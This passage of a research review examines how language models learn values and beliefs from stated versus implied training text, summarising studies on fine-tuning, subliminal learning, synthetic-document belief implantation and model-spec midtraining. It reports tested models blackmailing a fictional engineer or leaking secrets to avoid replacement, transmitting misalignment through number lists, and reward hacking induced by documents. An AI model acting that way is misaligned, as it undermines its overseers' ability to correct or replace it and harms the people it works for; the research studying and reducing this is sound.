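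Such training may change a model internally in quite a simple way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these tasks on Gemma 3 12B using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In one task, the model learned to always choose the safe option, although nothing in the training text marked which option was safe. The adapter added nearly the same vector, known as a steering vector, to the model's internal activity whatever the text was about, even a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. The words closest to this vector included "lowering" and "cautious". On most of the tasks, a single vector trained without an adapter worked at least as well as the adapter.

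Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept and that training only steers the model toward it. If so, text that implies a value should teach it most easily when the model already learned the concept in pretraining. Contempt for hobbies is a familiar attitude, so a few hundred sentences might be enough to strengthen it. This doesn't explain every case, though. When the researchers trained the model to take risks only after a trigger appeared, it learned the behavior but could not report the pattern.

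Explicit descriptions elsewhere in the training data may also help. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies. One of them, Pangolin, always answers in German. When the researchers put German replies in the model's conversation history and asked its name, it answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% without any replies. GPT-4o did not identify the other two chatbots this way, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did not identify any of the three. In a second test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to adopt one chatbot's habit of using words that begin with vowels. A copy that had seen the descriptions needed four rounds of training to reach a level that another copy reached after seven. If values work the same way, a critic's account of people who despise hobbies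 could help a model recognise the attitude in those people's own writing, where it goes unstated.

### Reactions that imply a belief about oneself

Wu and colleagues studied beliefs rather than facts, starting from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they remember, how they explain events and whether they try. The experiment used three negative beliefs (worthless, unlovable, incapable) and their opposites (worthy, lovable, capable).

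The training text consisted of short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. For each question, such as "What went through your mind?", GPT-4o wrote one reply from the perspective of each of the six beliefs and one neutral reply. There were 343 replies per belief (342 for "lovable"), and at most 1.2% of them contained words naming the belief. The researchers then trained one adapter per belief on each of ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

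The models were tested on a questionnaire of 96 situations, written by clinicians. Each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief, and the reply with the highest average log-probability per token counts as the model's choice. Nine clinically trained raters who did not know the answer key matched replies to the intended belief 79.5% of the time. The main results come from the 60 items on topics the training replies did not cover: outright statements of belief, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

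Each item offered six replies, so before training, models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points depending on the model, though they still chose other replies on more than half of the items. The share rose for all five kinds of item in all ten models. It rose most, by 19 to 32 points, for direct statements of belief and rules for living. Models trained only on reactions thus became more likely to pick a reply that stated the belief, which is the kind of carry-over between forms that the plimming experiment would test for.

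### Wording, tone and other simpler explanations

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained copies of three models on the neutral replies. In all 18 comparisons for each model, the copy trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral copy did. But the neutral copies also moved 14 to 24 points towards "worthy", so comparing the "worthy" copies only with the models before this training would have greatly overstated the effect of training on the belief.

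Shared wording explains part of the effect, even though no reply in the questionnaire appeared in the training text and only 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was larger on items where the reply for the trained belief resembled the training text more closely than the other replies did. It was 39 points in the third of items where this difference was greatest, and still 15 points in the third where it was smallest.

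Tone explains another part of the shift. To estimate how much, the researchers split each adapter's changes into parts and kept only those shared by all six beliefs or by all beliefs of the same tone. With only these shared parts, the shift fell from 23.1 to 8.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 19.4 to 6.9 in Qwen3-8B and from 17.5 to 8.3 in Gemma-4-E4B. By this measure, general gloom or cheerfulness accounted for between a third and a half of the effect, and the rest was specific to the belief. "Unlovable" was an exception, because models trained on it moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable". The clinicians also confused these two beliefs most often.

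A model might also learn mainly from the few sentences that come close to stating the belief. To test this, the researchers had two language models rate how easily a reader could infer the belief from each training sentence. They then trained some copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the half where the belief was easier to infer and others on the half where it was harder.

| Training sentences | Shift on immediate reactions | Shift on the five other kinds of item |
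|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 21.3 points | 21.7 points |
| Harder half | 17.6 points | 17.4 points |

The less revealing sentences taught the belief less strongly, but what the model learned from them spread about as far (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two halves' spread is 0.76 to 1.35). This gives some support to the idea that models learn from unstated content, but the evidence comes from only one model, and raters still found some sign of the belief in the less revealing sentences. Experiments that vary explicitness more sharply offer a stronger test.

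### Whose reactions they are

These models had learned the reactions as their own replies, but pretraining text consists almost entirely of other people's words. Wu and colleagues therefore presented the same sentences in three other ways. The table shows the shift, in percentage points, on the items that training did not cover.

| Presentation in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
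|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Sam's thoughts are the closest of these to ordinary text, and they kept at least three quarters of the effect. Models trained on them changed their judgements of Sam slightly more than their judgements of themselves. They also changed their judgements of Jordan, a person who appeared nowhere in training, so they had not learned the belief only as a fact about Sam. Qwen3-8B learned to predict the worksheet version best but generalised least from it. Text that presents a reaction as an example to examine seems to teach the belief less well than text in which someone just has the reaction.

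Ordinary corpora also include authors who disagree with each other. When the researchers replaced some replies with ones based on other negative beliefs, the model's lean became about six points less specific to the target belief than when they used neutral replies. A value that some authors presuppose and others contradict may therefore be much harder for a model to pick up than one that no author contradicts.

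### "I don't know"

The training also changed how the models answered factual questions. The researchers compared copies trained on "incapable" with copies trained on "capable", using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The two did about equally well. The researchers then added the option "I don't know". On questions that both copies had answered correctly before, the "incapable" copy gave this option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" copy did. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the averages were 20.3% and 3.6%.

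The models are unlikely to have copied this from the training text, where "I don't know" occurs in only four of the 343 "incapable" replies. It occurs in five of the "worthless" replies, which had a smaller effect. Wu and colleagues had predicted the result before running the test. They also correctly predicted that "worthless" copies would be less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own. They found no clear behavioural effect for "unlovable", and several other behaviours varied with tone regardless of the belief. The shift in questionnaire answers also persisted when the models' role changed. With no system prompt, or with a standard assistant prompt, it was 44% to 88% of its original size.

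This comes close to the working definition of a value, but the lean may be too consistent to be a belief in Beck's sense, because a person who feels incapable should react differently to an exam than to a sunny afternoon. When the researchers subtracted how much Llama-3.1-8B favoured each reply after the bare prompt "Say something", the shift shrank to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model seems to have acquired a general lean towards sounding like a certain kind of person, more than a way of interpreting particular events. A steering vector that acts on every text would produce a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues found such a vector, and adding it to an untrained model reproduced at most 30% to 60% of the shift, depending on the model.

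The experiment is indirect evidence about values like the one in the Maria sentence, mainly because its training texts conveyed the belief through emotional reactions rather than presupposition in the strict sense. Some of the replies probably do contain presuppositions ("I should have known I'd get it wrong" has one after "known"), but nobody sorted them by how they conveyed the belief. "I am incapable" is also a belief about oneself rather than a view of how people ought to live, and a model could treat the two quite differently. A language model wrote all the training text, from one belief at a time. The experiment also had no counterpart to the negated assertions, so it doesn't show whether a model had learned what the writer conveys or only which words go together.

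### Politics by association

For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Owen Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on just under 100 examples each, one to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and the other to name teams from the South. A favourite sports team is only loosely linked to a view on abortion, but Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative, and preregistered nine questions to test this.

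The prediction failed. Both copies' answers shifted away from the original model's, sometimes by a lot, but they shifted in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction. Both copies gave more support to the right to bear arms and to abortion. On gay marriage, the original model almost always answered 9 out of 9, but both copies occasionally answered 1. Their explanations were often confused, and one defended an answer on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the models may have learned to voice opinions of any kind, or may just have become less coherent. Without the Southern copy for comparison, the coastal copy's increased support for abortion would have looked like confirmation of the prediction.

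In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers, written in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. The right-leaning copy moved right on most other topics, including criminal justice, and the left-leaning copy moved left. Training a copy to prefer country music also raised its extremity score on prompts that probed hard-right views, from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the change was probably a general loss of restraint, because the copy trained on right-leaning economics became more extreme on hard-left prompts by about as much as on hard-right ones.

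The two studies used different models, so we can't be sure why their results conflict. One likely reason is that a team's name carries very little information about politics, whereas a whole answer about music or taxes contains many choices associated with an outlook. The economics answers also contain open arguments for economic positions, and only the wider ideology is unstated. Training on them therefore gives better evidence that models extend a stated view to new topics than that they absorb an unstated one.

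### Traits that pass through numbers

In all these experiments, a reader could in principle work out the hidden fact or belief from the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported a kind of transfer in which no reader could do this. A fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything but digits, spaces and basic punctuation, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fresh copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on numbers from a model that had no instruction about owls had no such effect.

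Harmful traits also transferred. One model wrote insecure code and gave harmful advice, and a student trained on numbers it generated gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

A theorem explains how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Let d be the small change to those parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd, and

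d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student never moves against the teacher's change and almost always moves partly along it, so it also improves at whatever the teacher learned. The calculation doesn't depend on what the inputs are about. A student with different starting parameters has a different matrix, so the product can be positive or negative.

The experimental results are mostly consistent. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass a preference on to other types of model, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, did affect each other. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt did not work either. That failure alone doesn't rule out that the numbers carry meaning, because prompts also failed in the hidden-cities experiment. But Graham and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 in the expected political direction by putting only five of their training examples in its prompt, so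 their text did contain something the model could read.

More recent work has relaxed the condition that teacher and student share an origin. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on numbers generated by one another, then counted the students that came to favour their teacher's favourite animal more than any control student did.

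| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All rows except the last are for Pythia models. Some preference can pass between unrelated models, but usually very little, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone can transmit a preference. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies, three small Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference.

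The student may not acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may just become more likely to mention owls in general, and that experiments with only such teachers cannot distinguish this from a preference. However, the students trained by Tang and colleagues favoured the animal much more strongly when asked about preferences than in unrelated contexts.

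Subliminal learning complicates any experiment that uses machine-written text. If a model writes the plimming stories and a copy of the same model trains on them, the copy could end up disliking plimming even if the stories conveyed nothing about it. Looking inside the copy might not show whether it learned from the stories' meaning, because researchers have found steering vectors both where models learn from meaning and where they learn from numbers. The safest precaution is to have an unrelated model write the stories. Wu and colleagues in effect did this, since GPT-4o wrote the reactions and the students were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. All ten students shifted by 14 to 24 points, which is hard to attribute to subliminal learning because that effect is faint or absent between model families.

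People wrote most pretraining text, so the theorem, which requires the source of the text to share parameters with the model, does not apply to it. The theorem matters more when developers train a model on the output of its predecessors, which is common practice. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that a student model can acquire a value preference through distillation on task data alone.

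## Training experiments that compare stating with implying

In the experiment on first-person reactions, models learned a belief less well from sentences that made it harder to infer, so stating the belief directly might teach it best. Researchers who want models to hold a chosen belief or value have tested this, and their results mostly favour stating it. These results are the main evidence against the idea that models learn values best from what texts leave unsaid.

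### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

The usual way to implant a belief in a model is synthetic document fine-tuning, or further training on machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant false facts, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They started from several paragraphs, called the universe context, describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for specific documents of each kind, and wrote and revised them.

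This gave 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without them the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, to predict all this text token by token, as in pretraining.

The trained models usually relied on the false fact even when nobody asked about it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven. Most also kept to it when told that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. The models held claims that contradict basic knowledge less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

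The probability that the original model gave to the false answer was a good predictor of how well the training worked across 24 false facts (r² was near 0.6 on most tests). A claim that conflicts with much of what a model has already learned is evidently harder to implant, even though training involves no check of whether it is true. The same may be true of values, but Slocum and colleagues tested only facts.

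### What made the documents work

To find out which features of the documents mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time.

| Change to the training text | Effect on the implanted belief |
|---|---|
| Fewer inconsistencies with the universe context | Much stronger |
| Clearer and more direct reinforcement of the claim | Much stronger |
| More realistic documents | Little difference |
| Famous, invented or no people and institutions behind the claim | No difference |
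| Everyday words instead of technical ones | Weaker on some tests |
| More varied instructions for writing the documents | Little difference on direct questions, much stronger on indirect tests |
| Plain expository text instead of documents | Weaker |

The second row is the best evidence here for being explicit, but the original documents were vague, so the ablation compares clear text with vague text. Either kind can assert or presuppose. For example, "A gas oven reaches the standard 450°F sooner" presupposes the baking temperature but still makes it clear. "Hot ovens have their admirers among bakers" is an assertion, but a reader would learn little from it about how to bake a cake.

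The last row supports the opposite conclusion. Models learned the claim less well from expository text, which stated it directly instead of presenting it as part of a news story or manual, even when the researchers matched the number of tokens. Lack of variety may be part of the reason. When the researchers trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, the models answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use the claim in other tasks.

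### Documents that assume what they teach

Documents written from inside an imagined world often take the facts of that world for granted. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) describe instructions that show how this happens. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, so they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts, each document preceded by a tag containing the fact it was about. They told the model that wrote the documents to vary the document type, register, length and stance towards the fact. The four stances were to state the fact explicitly, assume it as background, mention it in passing, or elaborate on it with supporting detail.

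The second stance is close to presupposition, and the third can easily involve it. One blog post, headed "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot", treats the end of Jupiter's storm as old enough news that textbooks now describe the storm in the past tense. The corpus therefore contains both stated and presupposed versions of the same claims. The researchers' ablations vary the mix of documents and chat examples, but not the stance.

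Sorting the documents by stance would not be enough to separate stating from implying in this model. The prompt before every document stated the fact, even when the document itself only assumed it. The model was not trained to predict that statement, but the statement was in its context.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 comparison models without the tag, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. These would be easier to adapt. Someone could train one copy on the documents that state a fact and another on those that assume it. If the four stances are equally common, each set would have about 2,500 documents. That may be enough, since implanted beliefs in the work by Slocum and colleagues typically appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The experimenter would first have to check that both sets convey the fact equally clearly, because a document that assumes a fact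 may also contain less information about it.

### Stated reasons and ambiguous examples

Explicit statements in training texts can also affect what a model infers from examples that leave the value unsaid. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. They did this after pretraining and before fine-tuning the models on example conversations.

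In the simplest experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, the conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with that preference might care about affordability, favour American products or just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values, then trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec. The data for the American version include a mock survey of Llama's food preferences and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack, written as if by Llama.

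Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer affordable things in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents generalised less well. The documents established which value lay behind the cheese preferences, which could have reflected either.

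This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o picked up a chatbot's habit faster after training on a description of it. But the cheese experiment doesn't show that the reason has to be stated. Documents that took for granted that good food is affordable might have worked just as well.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a harder problem, in which models managed a fictional company's email, discovered that they might be replaced, and could prevent it by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on single-turn conversations reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With many more of these conversations, though, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without midtraining, so the main advantage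 of midtraining there may be that it reduces the number of fine-tuning examples needed.

To test whether reasons help more than other added detail, the researchers compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added more detailed subrules of the same length as the explanations. They used the same amount of training text for each spec. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The advantage of explanations over subrules was clearest for one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

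### Examples with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying how much a text says about its values while keeping the behaviour the same. In earlier tests, Anthropic's assistant Claude had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They wrote similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%.

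They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant still declined the unethical option but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on responses generated with the best version of the instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

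The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but the set with more stated reasoning taught the lesson much better. The other set also included some reasoning about values. In one of its transcripts, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares a little stated reasoning with a lot, and the extra instructions may have changed other things, such as how carefully the assistant considered its options.

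An even smaller dataset, of three million tokens, worked at least as well. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. How fully an answer expresses the intended values can evidently matter more than the number of examples.

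Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These texts mixed stating and implying by design. The instructions for the documents called for quoting the constitution where that made sense, as in a blog post, but not referring to it at all in a science fiction story. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail.

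Many of the stories, however, narrated the AI's thoughts and explained its decisions rather than leaving readers to infer everything. The researchers are unsure which features made the stories work, and think it possible that any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked. One could test whether the narration matters by removing the inner monologue and keeping the plot, so that the model had to infer the AI's values from its actions and how the story turned out.

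### Reciting a value without acting on it

Training on explicit statements can produce a model that can describe a value but does not reliably act on it. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that training Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the intended traits made it far better at listing them than training on example chats alone. But the first models trained this way did not reliably show the traits in conversation. Of the two scores described earlier, their direct score would have risen without much change in what their answers presupposed.

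Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled more of the constitution also behaved better on the blackmail test. But models trained this way answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore learn an explicitly stated value only as a fact about a character called Claude.

In other work, stated content did carry over into behaviour, though sometimes less strongly on topics unlike those in training. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on documents that only discussed whether Claude tends to cheat on its tasks could raise or lower how much a model cheated. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on openly liberal or conservative conversations. Their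 answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected results on a test of gender bias.

Comparisons of documents with chats are harder to interpret, because the amount of training text often differs. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents with question-and-answer pairs that had similar pro-animal content. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million for the model trained on pairs, which learned only from the assistant's short answers. Slocum and colleagues found that chats taught a false fact as effectively as documents did once they trained the model on the user's words too. Documents may therefore seem more effective partly because the model learns to predict more of the text.

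Google DeepMind researchers also saw a model learn something that no example stated. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". The lesson was implicit in the proportions of the dataset. A corpus in which people mention painting mostly when someone has given it up could mislead a model in the same way.

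### When a document denies the claim

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that models trained on documents that flagged a claim as false came to believe the claim. This is evidence against the idea that models learn best from assertion because it commits the writer to a claim. The effect appeared in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and models also came to treat claims labelled as fictional as true. Training on chats flagged as malicious could also lead a model to behave in the same malicious way. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours representing the claims as true, and that a model can learn the negation but tends to lose it under further training.

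This suggests that explicit text may teach a claim better because it spells the claim out, which a document debunking the claim also has to do, rather than because it asserts it. If so, a clear presupposition could teach as well as a clear assertion, and a critic who quotes the town's contempt for painters to attack it could pass it on. However, a warning attached to a document differs somewhat from a "not" inside the sentence, so the result does not settle what a model would learn from "Maria's evenings of plimming weren't a waste". The plimming stories therefore need negated and quoted versions.

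### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies keeps the content of a value fixed and moves it from an asserted to a presupposed position. The cheese experiment would be a good place to do so, because its later conversations are the same for every copy and can reveal which value the earlier documents taught. The documents could be about a cheese shop instead of about Llama, so that no sentence tells the model what it is supposed to like. The three versions might contain sentences such as these:

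| Version | Sentence in the documents |
|---|---|
| Asserted | "Cheese ought to be affordable. The owner doesn't think so." |
| Presupposed | "The owner doesn't realise that cheese ought to be affordable." |
| Not endorsed | "The owner doesn't think that cheese ought to be affordable." |

In all three, the owner lacks the belief that cheese ought to be affordable. The writer asserts that belief in the first, presupposes it by using "realise" in the second, and takes no position in the third. The documents would also need many other wordings and settings, and the controls of the matched-corpus design.

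After giving each copy the same cheese conversations, the researcher would test whether it prefers affordable art and transport. If the asserted version had the largest effect, assertion would have an advantage beyond clarity. If the first two versions had equal effects and the third a smaller one, the model would have learned what the writer conveys, whether or not the writer asserts it. If all three had the same effect, the simplest explanation would be that the model had learned from "cheese ought to be affordable" wherever it appeared, regardless of who believed it.

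## What pretraining corpora and base models show

Most of the training experiments so far used text that researchers commissioned, often about a single belief. Ordinary pretraining text comes from millions of people who disagree with one another and are usually writing about something else. To find out what models learn from it, researchers can count what a corpus contains, examine the base model trained on it, or change the corpus and train again. They have done all three for values, but nobody has yet separated the values a corpus only presupposes from those it states.

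### Political leaning in the training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the politics of training data with that of the resulting models. The researchers chose three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data are public and do not overlap. Their random sample of each pretraining corpus contained between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents, excluding code and mathematics.

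Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model detected a leaning, the document received that model's label, and if they detected opposite leanings, it received Gemma's. On news articles that people had already rated, this procedure found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it probably understates the amount of left-leaning text.

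| Training data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (main pretraining) | OLMo 3 base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (end of pretraining) | OLMo 3 base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 base | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia base | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
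| Instruction-tuning data | OLMo 3 after instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3 after DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contain less political content than the pretraining data, but that content is more one-sided.

The last column compares data and models on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection and limits on migration. Another classifier judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the corpus's score on an issue is

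(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. The models had to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice applications, one of which concerns free childcare. Each statement came in 72 versions, and the researchers collected 30 answers to each version.

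The correlations average 0.88, but they are less informative than they look, partly because each rests on only eight points. The corpora all lean left on all eight issues, and the models do so on nearly all of them. A hypothetical model that leaned left equally strongly on every issue would have a correlation of 0.91 with the published RefinedWeb counts, higher than Falcon's 0.88. The corpora are also so similar, with a correlation of 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile, that Falcon's stances would match the Pile, on which it was not trained, about as well as they match RefinedWeb. There is some sign of a finer match, since law and order is the issue with the weakest stance in most of the corpora and most of the models. But the main finding is that corpora and models lean the same way, and that OLMo 3 already leaned that way before any tuning. Ceron and colleagues say that this association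 does not show that changing the data would change the model.

### Why document counts cannot isolate presuppositions

Even if the link is causal, it doesn't show whether models learned from what the documents assert or from what they take for granted. The prompt for labelling political leaning had the classifier consider loaded wording, political positions and choice of coverage together. Its examples of loaded wording include "death tax" and "estate tax", two names for the same tax. Someone who writes "The death tax raises little revenue" makes a claim about revenue and conveys hostility to the tax through its name. The classifier can label both that text and an essay that openly argues for abolishing the tax as right-leaning. The stance classifier likewise counted a document as supporting a policy whether its support was explicit or strongly implied.

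Sorting documents by whether they assert a political view or presuppose it would not be enough to show which kind of content a model learned the view from, because the two tend to occur together. People who argue against the estate tax also tend to call it the death tax, so a corpus with more assertions of the view will usually have more presuppositions of it too. A model's stance would then correlate with both counts, even if the model had learned it from only one kind of content.

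Many presupposed values may also be in the roughly 95% of documents that the classifier labelled neutral. A topic analysis found that these documents were mostly non-political, with casual conversation, programming and arithmetic among the largest groups. A cookery blog that assumes mothers do the cooking would probably count as neutral, but it could teach a model more about the division of housework than a party manifesto. As with reporting bias in general, a search for explicit positions is most likely to miss the values that nobody in a community disputes.

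The models' answers have a similar limit, since agreement with a statement is only a direct measure.

### What base models lean towards

The words that base models prefer provide more indirect evidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model assigned to them. Some nouns concerned agency (individual achievement and freedom) and others concerned communion (love, family and friendship). The base version of Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher than the base version of Gemma 2 2B did, and ranked communion words lower.

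The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing. If Llama merely gave agency words a higher probability in general, it should have done so in both cases. The reversal suggests that the models associate these words with good and bad to different degrees. But prompts about "the greatest thing ever" explicitly call for a value judgement, so they do not test what the models take for granted. Meta and Google have not released the training data for these models, so outside researchers cannot trace the difference to particular texts, let alone to particular ways of conveying a value.

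Testing a base model with direct questions can also understate how much moral information it contains. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked four base models to judge claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance. The researchers then used an algorithm that requires no human answers. It starts with a few random true-or-false labels and revises them, looking for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. The resulting labels agreed with human judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models.

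That result is about knowledge of what people approve of, not about what the models favour.

### Moral distinctions inside the model

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for moral concepts in the internal activity of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, comparing the base and tuned versions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

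Their probe starts from about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a comparison set about breaches of mere convention. At every layer of the network, a model represents the text it has read so far as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded h at the last token of each scenario and computed

v = (average h for care) − (average h for the comparison scenarios)

and likewise for the other foundations. After scaling v to length one, they could score any new text by the product v · h, which is large when the text's representation points in the direction of v.

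They then applied these directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The models received only the text of the posts. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, posts about the foundation tended to score higher than comparison posts. The paper calls this linear separability, although the two groups' scores overlap. The gap between the groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In the weakest cases, a post about the foundation outscored a comparison post slightly more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Each figure comes from the layer with the largest separation, so the results look somewhat better than they would have if the layer had been chosen in advance.

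Post-training changed this structure differently across model families. At the base model's best layer, tuning increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the separation for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama 3.1 70B changed little. Since every base model already had the distinctions, Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires a moral structure created in pretraining.

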